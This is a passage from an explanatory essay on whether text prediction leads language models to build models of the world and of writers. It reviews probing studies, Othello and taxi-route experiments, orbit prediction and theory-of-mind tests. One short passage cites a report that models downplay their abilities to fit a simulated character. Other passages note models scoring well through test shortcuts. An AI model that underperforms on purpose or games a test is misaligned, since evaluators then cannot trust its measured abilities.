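| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

Almost identical scores on the real task thus give very different evidence, because the small neural network could have learned much of the task by itself. Researchers still use control tasks, but even a selective probe shows only that the information is present. To test whether the model uses it, they have to change the activations and see whether the predictions change, as they did with the sentiment unit and later with models of board games.

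### Facts from filled-in blanks

Fabio Petroni and colleagues (2019) tested models for factual knowledge without training a probe, by having them fill in the blank in sentences such as "Dante was born in ___". On a large collection of facts from Wikidata, BERT's first choice was right 32.3% of the time. Transformer-XL, a next-token model, scored 18.3%, lower than the 22.0% from always giving the most common answer for each type of question.

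Nina Poerner and colleagues soon showed that some of BERT's correct answers could come from names alone, since a person with an Italian-sounding name was probably born in Italy. BERT did worse once they removed questions that were easy to guess. Evidence for the broader claim, that prediction stores facts in the weights, has become much stronger since. GPT-3 correctly answered 71% of questions in the TriviaQA quiz dataset without access to documents, after seeing some examples in its prompt.

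### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A model can also score well by exploiting flaws in a test. Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied BERT after further training on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. BERT got about 84% right on the standard test. They wrote new pairs in which the second sentence used the same words as the first but did not follow from it, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". BERT got fewer than 20% of these right, while random guessing would get half. It had learned that when two sentences share words, one usually follows from the other.

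Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao (2019) found a similar shortcut in a test of reasoning about arguments. BERT had to choose which of two statements connected a reason to a claim, and its best score was 77%, close to the 80% of untrained people. But words like "not" appeared more often in the correct statement. When Niven and Kao added a mirrored copy of each question, with the claim negated and the answers swapped, these words no longer indicated the correct answer, and BERT's score fell to chance.

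Both groups tested models after further training on labelled examples. Their results show that this training may not draw on anything deeper learned in pretraining when an easier pattern gives the right answers, but they don't rule out that pretraining learned something deeper. The warning about test scores has held. A recent example is the Qwen models, whose scores needed checking and which Huang and colleagues left out of their mathematics comparison. But pretraining can also help a model avoid relying on a shortcut. Lifu Tu and colleagues reported in 2020 that pretrained models did better on the misleading sentence pairs when their training data contained a few examples that broke the pattern, and that removing those examples made them worse.

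## Whether predicting text requires a model of the world

The early text predictors learned grammar, sentiment and some facts. Premise 4 is the larger claim that the regularities a network finds include those of the world the text describes. Sutskever's 2023 version is that predicting a token well means understanding the reality behind it. His argument can be divided into five steps.

1. Something outside the text led to each token, such as an event, a place or a calculation.
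2. Different causes lead to different tokens, so information about the causes improves predictions.
3. A predictor with a low enough loss must therefore contain that information and keep it up to date as the text goes on.
4. Training brings real networks to a loss that low.
5. What a network has built up in this way also gives right answers in cases its training text did not cover.

Few people would dispute that events shape text, or that an ideal compressor would make use of them, but real networks may find easier ways to lower their loss. In a March 2023 conversation with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, Sutskever gave the example of a detective novel that ends by naming the culprit. If there are eight suspects, a predictor that gives each the same probability has a loss of 3 bits on the name. Another might learn from other novels that the culprit is usually the least suspicious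 character, and give the right name a probability of 0.5. This lowers its loss to 1 bit without using any clues, so only the last bit requires solving the crime.

People in this debate also use "world model" in two senses. Researchers who study the inside of networks usually mean an internal state from which an observer could reconstruct the situation behind the data. Others mean structure that gives right answers in new cases, including about what would happen after some action. *MetaOthello* (2026) similarly distinguishes a representation of the current state from the models used in reinforcement learning, which predict how a state will change. A model could have the first without the second, just as a satnav can show a driver's position correctly but give wrong directions off the usual route because its map has the wrong streets. Most of the evidence for world models in language models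 concerns the first sense, and most of the evidence against them concerns the second.

### A board inside a game predictor

The best-known evidence for a readable state comes from *Emergent World Representations* (2022), by Kenneth Li and colleagues. They chose the board game Othello because it is simpler than chess but has far too many possible games for a network to memorise. Players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs change colour. Li and colleagues wrote each game as a list of the squares played, such as D3, with no information about colours, rules or the board. They trained an eight-layer transformer with 25 million weights on 20 million of these lists. A program picked the moves at random from the legal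 ones, so the games contained no strategy to learn.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecked the released network and found that it predicted a legal next move in 99.94% of positions. Legality depends on the colours of the discs, and one move can change many of them, but the network might still have relied on memorised sequences. Li and colleagues therefore trained probes to read each square from the network's activations. Probes that were small neural networks were right 88% to 98% of the time, depending on the layer, while linear probes were right only 76% to 79% of the time. The small neural networks may have worked out some of the board themselves, since Hewitt and Liang had shown with random labels that such probes can learn a lot on their own.

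In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues then trained linear probes to tell whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) describes how the two sets of labels relate. On odd-numbered moves, a black disc belongs to the player about to move, and on even-numbered moves it belongs to the opponent.

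Suppose one activation is +1 when the disc on a square belongs to the player about to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent. A linear probe can read ownership directly from this activation, but it can't read color, because a black disc produces +1 and −1 on alternate moves. The rule for legal moves also depends on ownership.

With the new labels, the linear probe in the 2026 recheck was right 99% of the time, as often as the nonlinear one. A high score can still mislead if the task is easy, so *How High Is 0.6?* also calculated a floor, the score a probe would get if it knew only how the board would look had no disc ever changed colour. With a floor of 87%, for example, a score of 99% would cover 12 of the 13 available points. The linear probe covered 92% of the distance between the floor and a perfect score, so most of what it read must have come from tracking the colour changes.

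To test whether the network uses this internal board, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's output was a board with one disc changed, then let the network finish its calculation. The edit reduced the average difference between the network's predicted moves and the legal moves on the altered board from about 2.7 moves to about 0.1. The edits also worked for boards that no legal game could reach, so the network could not have memorised them. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that editing along the linear directions had the same effect.

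The result holds across several architectures. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on the game. They matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy without using labelled boards, and the features were very similar across models.

### Places, dates and a robot

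In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for similar structure in Meta's Llama 2 models, which had learned from ordinary text. They fed in tens of thousands of place names and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude. They scored the probes by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. For the largest model, with 70 billion weights, R² was about 0.91 for places around the world and 0.36 for places within New York City. Probes for the year in which a historical figure died reached about 0.84. Larger models gave better results throughout.

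It is less clear how much of this map is in the model and how much the probe learned in training. The probe was trained on the true coordinates of most places, and it did worse, though still better than chance, when Gurnee and Tegmark left a whole country out of the training data. Counting which words appear together can also recover some geography. Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan used this method in 2009 to estimate the positions of American cities from their names in newspapers. A place's coordinates are also fixed, so storing them does not require a model to track a changing situation.

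*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2024), by Charles Jin and Martin Rinard of MIT, tested whether a model trained to predict program text also learns to represent what the programs do. They trained a transformer on about a million short programs that steer a robot around a grid. Each example gave the grid before and after the program, but not the steps in between. As training went on, probes read the robot's intermediate positions and directions from the model's activations more and more accurately. The model eventually wrote correct programs for about 92% of new problems.

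Jin and Rinard also tested whether the probe was interpreting the program by itself. Without changing the model, they gave the commands new meanings, worked out where the robot would have gone under those meanings, and trained new probes to read those positions. If the probes had been doing all the interpreting, they would have learned the new meanings about as easily as the real ones, but they did much worse. The model had therefore done part of the interpreting, although its training text never described the intermediate states.

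### Right turns on the wrong map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that legal predictions are weak evidence of a world model. They imagined a version of Connect 4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, until the board is full. A program that always gives each column a probability of one seventh, with no information about the board, would make legal moves in more than 99% of positions, because columns fill up only near the end.

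They then trained transformers to give directions in Manhattan. They took pickup and drop-off points from real taxi rides and generated routes between them on a street map with 4,580 intersections. Each training sequence contained a start, a destination and a list of directions such as north or southeast. One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after each street's length was randomly changed to imitate traffic, and a third from random wandering.

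Vafa and colleagues based their tests on a theorem that, in a system with a finite number of states, any two different states allow different continuations, though the difference may appear only many steps later. The compression test takes two partial routes that have reached the same intersection and have the same destination, and checks whether the network accepts the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes routes that end in different states and measures how many of the continuations that distinguish those states the network gets right. They also replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal one at various rates.

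| Training routes | Probe finds current intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, 1% detours | 10% detours | 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest with traffic | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

All the networks predicted a legal next turn almost every time, and 96% to 99% of their routes were valid when there were no detours. But when the researchers drew a street map from the routes of the network trained on random wandering, some streets ran in physically impossible directions and others had to pass over the streets below. As a check, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network made mistakes. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to Manhattan, so occasional random errors alone did not explain the flaws in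 the network's map.

The kind of training data mattered a lot. The network trained on random routes received 4.7 billion tokens and the one trained on shortest routes only 120 million, so quantity could explain part of the gap in performance. But the network trained on traffic routes did as badly as the shortest-route network, even though it received 1.7 billion tokens and had as many weights (1.5 billion) as the random-route network. Random routes constantly show what happens after a wrong turn, which shortest routes rarely do.

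Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in two Othello networks from Li and colleagues. The network trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression and kept producing legal games under detours. The network trained on championship games scored 0.00 for compression, and only 5% of its games were valid with 10% detours. It was also trained on far fewer games, about 140,000.

The scores depend on a cutoff, because a language model gives every token some probability. Vafa and colleagues counted a turn as accepted if its probability was above 1%. With a cutoff of 0.01%, the random-route network's compression score rose from about 0.5 to 0.79, and its distinction score stayed near 1. Some of its apparent incoherence therefore came from small probabilities falling on different sides of the cutoff. The shortest-route network reached only 0.36, so its map was poor at either cutoff.

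Longer training also helped. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained for six passes over the random routes instead of one. A model trained only on next-token prediction then scored 0.65 for compression, and 85% of its routes were valid at a detour rate of 75%. Adding a second objective, predicting the network's own next internal state, raised these figures to 0.71 and 95%. They argue that a transformer can look back at every earlier token, so next-token prediction does not push it to summarise the past in one consistent state. On ordinary text the extra objective made little difference, raising a 1.3-billion-weight model's average benchmark score from 58.8 to 59.2.

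### Planets without gravity

Kepler could predict where planets would be without knowing why they moved as they did, and Newton's law of gravitation later explained their motion. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict each planet's next coordinates as tokens. Its predictions were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

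The researchers then trained the network further on a small number of examples from a new task, predicting the gravitational force on a planet. They reasoned that a learner's guesses from little information reveal what it assumes. A network that had learned Newton's law would need only a few examples, because force is a simple function of the masses and the distance. The trained network's force predictions for our solar system were poor.

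They also looked for the formula that best matched the model's predictions in five samples of other solar systems. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The search returned a different formula for each sample. One was the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass, which does not depend on distance. The same search found the correct law every time when applied to a simple predictor with access to the true masses, positions and velocities, so the method could have found it.

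Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame much of this on how the 2025 study turned coordinates into tokens. The study cut each axis into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token, starting from a random vector. The network therefore began by treating neighbouring positions as unrelated, and had to learn from data which bins were close together. After 20 billion tokens it had learned this only roughly, with an R² of 0.86 between the vectors and the true positions. Without accurate positions it could not calculate distances or gravity.

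In smaller experiments, Liu and colleagues found that the error in this learned map shrank with more data and grew with more bins. By their fitted formula, using 1,024 bins instead of 64 requires about 25 times as much data for the same error. Tokenizers also split numbers in ordinary text into tokens, so the problem may not be limited to simulated planets.

Accurate prediction also leaves open which method the network uses. If the time between observations is short, two positions determine the next one:

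next position = 2 × current − previous − (GM × current / r³) × (time step)²

Here r is the distance from the sun, and GM is a constant that sets the strength of its gravity. With GM = 1 and a time step of 0.2, a planet that was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0) will next be at (0.980, 0.199). A network can get the same answer without representing force, by fitting an ellipse to all the earlier positions and continuing the curve. Liu and colleagues report that transformers with a long context did this. Transformers whose attention reached back only a few steps developed representations of force after the researchers also fed in coordinates as plain numbers and added slight noise to them during training.

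These changes make modest assumptions, that space is continuous and that the recent past is enough for prediction. But people chose them with physics in mind, and Chung advised removing such structure as compute grows. Liu and colleagues did not show that a larger network with more data would find Newton's law without these changes. Adding data improved their network's map of positions, but the improvement slowed as they added more.

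### Rules of thumb, and larger models

If these networks did not learn the rules of their worlds, they may have learned many separate shortcuts that work on typical data, which researchers call a bag of heuristics. In *AGI Is Not Multimodal*, published in The Gradient, Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, gives the example of a rule the Othello network had learned, that if nobody has played B4 before A4, then B4 is empty. This is false whenever a player takes B4 after A4. Spiegel's general objection is that next-token prediction favours whatever is easiest to learn, which is seldom a true model of the world.

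Vafa and colleagues found further support for this view in 2025. When they trained Othello networks to reproduce the board, the boards they produced often contained errors but still allowed exactly the right set of next moves. The networks had recovered as much of the board as the prediction task required. Next-move training still helped with other tasks. A transformer trained to tell which colour had more discs was right 95.6% of the time after next-move training and 75.4% without it.

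A network can also use heuristics to work out a state. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the Othello network as first updating its representation of the board and then deriving the legal moves from it, and looks for single neurons that follow simple rules. Thousands of such rules, each right most of the time, could together produce a board that is 99% correct. Unlike a rule that always holds, these heuristics will fail mostly in unusual positions, which fits the results with detours.

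It is hard to tell how far any of this applies to large text models. Spiegel points out that the moves of an Othello game determine the whole board, while no written description determines the whole physical situation. This makes Othello easier than the real world for a predictor. In another way it is harder, because the Othello network received only lists of moves, while a text model also reads explanations of the rules. Newton's law, for example, appears on many web pages, so a language model can learn the formula without inferring it from orbits.

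In mid-2025, Vafa and colleagues gave three models that reason before answering (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of a planet at 450 moments and the force at 10 of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. The models estimated most of the missing values badly, and none of the formulas behind their answers was Newton's law of gravitation. The test covered only five solar systems, and the models might have done better if they had been told what the numbers were. Still, the result suggests that a model can learn a law from text and fail to recognise where it applies.

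The 2024 study had found something similar with seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed where three people sat. But when two differently worded sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it usually gave different answers about which further clues were allowed (its compression score was 0.21). Companies have released much stronger models since GPT-4 came out in 2023, so neither test is good evidence about current ones.

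The taxi and Othello results suggest that the variety of the training data matters most. Web text covers an extremely wide range of subjects, and different authors describe the same places and events from many angles. But it resembles the championship games in that people mostly write about sensible actions and seldom record what would have followed from strange ones. The results therefore give qualified support to step 3 of Sutskever's argument. Prediction pushes networks to build an internal state, but that state can be wrong where a correct one would not have improved predictions of the training text.

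### The octopus on the telegraph cable

Some researchers reject the claim on the more basic ground that text contains no meaning to learn. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller define form as the marks or sounds of language, and meaning as the relation between form and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. They argue that a system trained only on form has no way to learn that relation.

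Bender and Koller illustrate this with two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus, which is good at spotting patterns but has never been on land, taps the cable. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders in the other's place. It manages small talk, where plausible replies are enough. Then the islander writes that a bear is attacking and that she has only some sticks, and asks how to defend herself. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, so Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot help. They gave GPT-2 a similar message, and its replies were useless.

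Later models answer such questions sensibly, so the example was wrong as a prediction about behaviour. One reason is that the octopus overhears only two people, while a language model's corpus includes accounts of bear attacks and advice from people who survived them. Bender and Koller could answer that the model is passing on what others understood. Their argument is about what a system learns, which no test of its replies can settle.

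William Merrill and colleagues gave a more exact version in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021). They supposed that a learner can look up whether any two expressions, such as "2 + 3" and "5", are equal in a given context. If every expression has the same value wherever it appears, the learner can work out which expressions mean the same thing without being told their values. If values depend on context, as with variables in a program, this can be impossible for any algorithm. Words that depend on context, such as "she" and "tomorrow", are common in ordinary language.

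This result concerns worst-case guarantees, so a network may still learn a particular language well enough in practice. Jin and Rinard's model did so for robot commands, but their language had no variables, so the experiment did not test the difficult case.

Other replies dispute the definition of meaning. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022) that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, which text can convey. "Bear", for example, is connected to danger, fur, forests and running away. On this view, the octopus would know part of the meaning of "bear" and would learn more of it as it overheard more.

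In the Gradient essay, Spiegel accepts that text can teach a model to talk sensibly about objects but doubts that this requires knowing anything about them. A grammar could allow "the apple is in the fridge" and forbid "the fridge is in the apple" using a special rule for the two nouns. A large enough corpus could teach all such rules, but with 1,000 objects there are 999,000 ordered pairs of one object inside another. Storing a rough size for each object takes only 1,000 numbers and is enough to decide most of the pairs, including ones that nobody has written about. If compression pushes networks towards shorter descriptions (premise 3), it should favour storing sizes over separate rules. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes suggest that something like this happens with locations.

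### Predicting what people say

In his 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton said that language models mimic people, and that it is the people who have a model of the world. The models "have the ability to predict what a person would say", he said, but not what will happen. This objection would stand even if models learned much of the meaning of text.

Patel replied that nobody could imitate trillions of tokens of internet text without building a model of the world, and that language models contain the best world models so far. When Sutton said that a chatbot has no prediction of how a person will respond to it, Patel pointed out that anyone can ask it for one. Sutton answered that this is not a real prediction, because the model will not change if the person responds differently. Patel said that next-token prediction consists of predicting and then adjusting to the surprise. But Sutton saw the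 next token as something the model should say, and therefore as an action rather than the world's response.

Text can fall on both sides of that division. If a chemist's notebook records that she added acid to marble and that it fizzed, a model that predicts "fizzed" has predicted both what she wrote and what happened, because she wrote down what she observed. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) makes the point formally. When a sequence alternates between actions and observations, predicting its tokens in order means learning which action comes next in a given situation and which observation follows a given action. Web text contains many such sequences, mixed in with other text.

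When people are mistaken or leave things out, predicting what they say differs from predicting what will happen. If most writers on a subject share a false belief, a model lowers its loss by repeating it. If everyone leaves out a step because it is too obvious, the model gets little evidence about that step. Zhu concludes that ordinary language pretraining does not guarantee reliable predictions after unfamiliar actions or over long sequences of actions. The taxi networks also failed under these conditions.

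Sutton's point about surprise concerns learning after training, when a model's weights are normally fixed. Patel argued that models still adapt within a conversation, for example by writing that an approach to a mathematics problem is wrong and starting again. Sutton replied that models make no changes based on what happens next. He also distinguished mathematics, where a system can work out the consequences of its assumptions, from the physical world, where it has to learn consequences by observation.

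## Whether predicting text requires a model of its writers

Sutton's objection that language models only mimic people leaves open what good mimicry requires. The second half of premise 4 holds that the regularities in text include the people who wrote it. Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford University, argued for a strong version of this in PsyPost (2025), saying that people draw on reasoning, personality and emotion when they write, so a network that predicts their next word "must model these processes". The weaker claim that a model can lower its loss by inferring what kind of person is writing follows almost directly from the definition of the loss.

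### An unsigned account of a storm

The author of a training text affects its words but is usually not described in them, so statisticians would call the author a hidden variable. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) treats each document as the result of two random draws, first a hidden context and then tokens whose probabilities depend on that context.

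Suppose an unsigned account of a storm at sea is equally likely to be by the ship's captain or a passenger, and the predictor has to continue the words "By midnight I was on the". Suppose also that the captain would write "bridge" 80% of the time and the passenger 10% of the time. The best prediction is an average of the two, weighted by how probable each author is. Each earlier sentence shifts the odds according to how much more likely one author was to write it.

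| Sentence just read | Evidence about the author | Odds, captain to passenger | Probability of "bridge" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1 to 1 | 0.45 |
| "We cleared the harbour at 0600." | 3 times as likely from the captain | 3 to 1 | 0.63 |
| "The wind backed to the north-west." | 5 times as likely from the captain | 15 to 1 | 0.76 |
| "I had never been so frightened." | 30 times as likely from the passenger | 1 to 2 | 0.33 |

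With no evidence about whether the captain or the passenger is writing, a predictor's average loss on whether the next word is "bridge" is 0.99 bits. A predictor that knew the author would average 0.60 bits, and its loss would also be lower at every later point where the two would write differently. Training therefore favours any internal feature that tracks the odds of each author, even though nobody labels the authors. But such a feature need not represent anyone's thoughts, since one that responded to nautical vocabulary would capture much of the gain.

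### Authors inside a network

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argued that language models sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions. He argued that these representations affect the model's predictions in the same way that the writer's state of mind affects the writing.

Andreas illustrated this with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe a different set, and the rest believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article is a list of ten statements by a single unnamed author. Andreas trained an LSTM on 10,000 articles and had it generate new ones. Of these, 31% were consistent with the first kind of author, 33% with the second, and 36% only with the third. The network had reproduced the mixture of authors and kept each article consistent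 with one kind of author, although the encyclopedia as a whole contradicted itself.

A linear probe on the network's activations at the fifth token identified the kind of author 98% of the time. When Andreas started the network from the average activations for the first kind of author, it produced that kind of author's statements 89% of the time, so the network used the information as well as storing it.

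Andreas's evidence from real text covers less. OpenAI's sentiment unit tracked whether a reviewer was pleased, which is one simple intention. In a 2021 study that he co-wrote, probes read the state of objects from models' activations with up to 97% accuracy. When the researchers edited a model's representation of a beaker so that the beaker was empty, the model never generated an instruction to pour from it. This is better evidence that the model represents the beaker than that it represents the writer. Andreas says the experiments show narrow slices of beliefs and intentions, not general representations of them.

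A network trained on millions of authors also has no single point of view. The pseudonymous writer janus centred a 2022 essay on this idea, describing GPT as a simulator. Astral Codex Ten explains the idea by comparing GPT to physics, since GPT determines how texts play out as physics determines how events do. The laws of physics favour neither player in a chess match, and similarly one network can continue a speech for or against a policy. On this view, goals and beliefs belong to the characters in the text, not to the network.

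If a model predicts text by simulating its writers, a low test score may reflect the character that the prompt elicited rather than the model's ability. Janus describes a user who got a poor answer to a question, then got a good one by asking how a super-smart AI would answer it. The first answer was a plausible continuation of a text containing the question, since many such texts contain poor answers. *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* similarly reports that models adjust how capable they appear to suit the character they are simulating.

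### What Sam believes about the bag

Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to track what other people know, want and believe. They often test it in children with stories about false beliefs. In one of Kosinski's stories, a bag contains popcorn but its label says "chocolate". Sam, who had never seen the bag before, reads the label but doesn't look inside. Anyone who tracks Sam's belief will expect her to tell a friend she has found a bag of chocolate.

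In early 2023, Kosinski reported in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* that the January 2022 version of GPT-3 solved 70% of 40 such tasks, about as many as six-year-olds. Ullman then made small changes to the stories and gave them to GPT-3.5 (*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, 2023). Each change in the table should have led Sam to expect popcorn, or at least given her no reason to expect chocolate.

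| Change to the story | Probability of "chocolate" after "She believes that the bag is full of" |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam that it holds popcorn, and she believes the friend | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

The answers also depended on the wording of the prompt. With the transparent bag, changing the ending to "She loves eating" made "popcorn" the more probable answer, and adding a stray double space to the story reversed this again. In a second story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is out. GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that Mark thought the cat was in the basket, even though he had moved it himself.

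Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than a high average. If a machine answers 100 small multiplications correctly but fails on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised the small ones, and a success rate of 99% would hide this.

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) responded to such criticism with a stricter test. Each false-belief story came with three variants in which the character's belief was true, for example because she had looked in the bag. The test also repeated all four stories with the popcorn and the chocolate swapped. Each story had two prompts, so a model had to answer all 16 correctly to solve one task. Older models now solved none of the 40 tasks. GPT-3.5 solved 20%, and GPT-4 solved 75%, again about as many as six-year-olds.

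The strict scoring makes weak results look worse than they are. If errors were independent, a model that answered 90% of the prompts correctly would solve only about 19% of the tasks, and one that answered 98% correctly would solve 72%. The improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 could therefore reflect a modest gain in accuracy per answer.

GPT-4 passed controls much like the ones GPT-3.5 had failed, so Ullman's results do not describe later models. They do show that a model can score well without tracking beliefs. *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (Pang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about the revised test, whose controls exclude simple rules of thumb but not every form of associative learning.

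Scores can also understate a model's ability. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* compared GPT and Llama 2 models with 1,907 people on a wider range of tests. GPT-4 matched or exceeded people at recognising false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, but did poorly at detecting a faux pas, a remark whose speaker does not realise that it will offend. Follow-up tests indicated that the cause was extreme caution about committing to a conclusion, not a failure to infer what the speaker knew. Llama 2 did better than people on the same test, possibly only because it tended to say that characters were ignorant, which is the right answer in a faux pas story.

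*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) covers 58 papers and finds that most work has concentrated on false beliefs. Psychologists have used false-belief stories for decades, so a model may have learned from its training text how they usually end.

### Games against an opponent

A model can rely less on familiar stories when it plays a game, because its opponent's next move depends on what the model has just done. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models and people play an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk at the same time as an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was a program that adapted to the employee's expectations, so players had to consider how their own choices would affect the employer's.

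In the game, 67 people and at least 49 copies of each model played 150 rounds. Some copies received an extra instruction to predict the employer's choice before making their own.

| Model | Mean payoff, ordinary prompt | Mean payoff, told to predict first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Not tested |

GPT-5 and the instructed GPT-4.1 did about as well as people, and the rest did significantly worse. The instruction raised every model's payoff, which Sohail and colleagues attribute to better reasoning about the opponent. Their results make this doubtful for DeepSeek and Gemini. GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's choice better than chance, but DeepSeek did no better than chance and Gemini did worse. Groups that changed their choice more often also tended to earn more, so part of the gain may have come from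 less repetitive play.

The second game was a version of rock-paper-scissors with the moves renamed J, Q and Z, because language models have biases about the usual names. Players met three computer opponents in turn. One did not reason about the player, and the other two reasoned one and two steps deep. GPT-5 adjusted the depth of its reasoning to the opponent and outperformed the human players.

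This is better evidence that a language model can model another agent than the stories are. But OpenAI trained GPT-5 to reason before it answers, so we can't tell from this result how much of the ability came from next-token prediction. All these tests also involve characters and opponents, while premise 4 is about writers. A model that infers the beliefs of a character in a story may still have only a rough idea of the novelist.

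### When a text is harder to predict than to write

Yudkowsky argued in a 2023 essay, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, that predicting a text can require much more ability than writing it, so a perfect predictor of human writing would need more than human ability.

One of his examples is a web page that lists hashes, each followed by its plaintext. A hash function turns any text into a string of apparently random characters. A computer can calculate a hash almost instantly, but there is no practical way to run a good hash function backwards. The page's writer chooses a plaintext, calculates its hash and writes the hash first, so the predictor has to work out the plaintext from the hash.

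Suppose each plaintext consists of eight random lowercase letters. There are about 209 billion possibilities, so a predictor that cannot reverse the hash has a loss of 37.6 bits per plaintext. A predictor that could reverse it would have a loss of almost zero. The author didn't need to reverse the hash, because they already had the plaintext.

Ordinary text contains milder versions of the same problem. A model predicting the results section of a scientific paper has to anticipate what the researchers observed. An author may spend days on a paragraph that the model has to predict with a fixed amount of computation per token. People also make mistakes without trying, but a model has to work out which mistakes a particular person will make. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who can imitate someone's errors convincingly without being prone to them herself.

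A model can therefore keep lowering its loss by improving past human level, but training won't necessarily produce that improvement. Yudkowsky himself says that GPT will not predict the factors of large numbers. Commenters on the essay objected that its title makes a claim about trained networks, while its argument covers only the training task. Others objected to his statement that this task is harder than being a human, because people could also achieve their goals better with more ability than anyone has. These objections don't refute the narrower point that human ability is not enough to reach the lowest possible loss.

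### Answers nobody has written

A model that predicts text better than people do won't necessarily give better answers than they do. The small model that beat nearly all of Buck and colleagues' players at prediction understood web pages less well than those players did.

In the March 2023 interview, Patel suggested to Sutskever that next-token prediction could only match human performance. Sutskever replied that someone could ask a good enough network what a person of great insight, wisdom and capability would do. Even if no such person exists, he argued, the network could extrapolate from what it has learned about how ordinary people's thoughts and characteristics lead to their behaviour. He expected this to work to a considerable degree, but with limits.

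A model can do better than the average writer without extrapolating. Suppose 60% of writers solve a certain problem correctly and the others make scattered mistakes. A program that always chooses the model's most probable answer will be right every time on that problem. On other problems, it will repeat any misconception that most writers share.

Stephanie Lin and colleagues built a test called TruthfulQA from questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. Andreas reports that, with an ordinary prompt, larger models gave wrong answers more often than smaller ones, and about 38% of answers were truthful. The figure rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. The models could therefore give many true answers that an ordinary prompt did not elicit, and the implied author affected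 which answers they gave.

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in 2025 that better prediction will not stop language models from reproducing human errors. Pretraining moves a network towards the distribution of text on the web, which includes its authors' ignorance and mistakes. At first, better prediction also makes the network's answers truer, because a network with little knowledge makes mistakes that few writers would make. Eventually, the network reduces its loss further by modelling people's mistakes more exactly, so better prediction no longer makes its answers truer.

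Millidge gives the example of the prompt "The solution to alignment is:", where alignment means making AI systems do what people intend. Even if a network could work out a solution, writing it would be a poor prediction, because nobody on the web has solved the problem and many people say so. Presenting the prompt as a textbook from 2050 does not help much, since text like that on today's web comes mostly from discussions of prompting and from fringe forums.

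A prompt can make a model more likely to write like the more capable authors in its corpus. But web pages that claim to quote a uniquely brilliant person are mostly written by novelists and other ordinary writers, so the most accurate continuation is their idea of brilliance. If only one document in 10,000 with a given opening contained a real solution to a problem, a perfect predictor would produce the solution about once in 10,000 attempts, even if it could write it every time.

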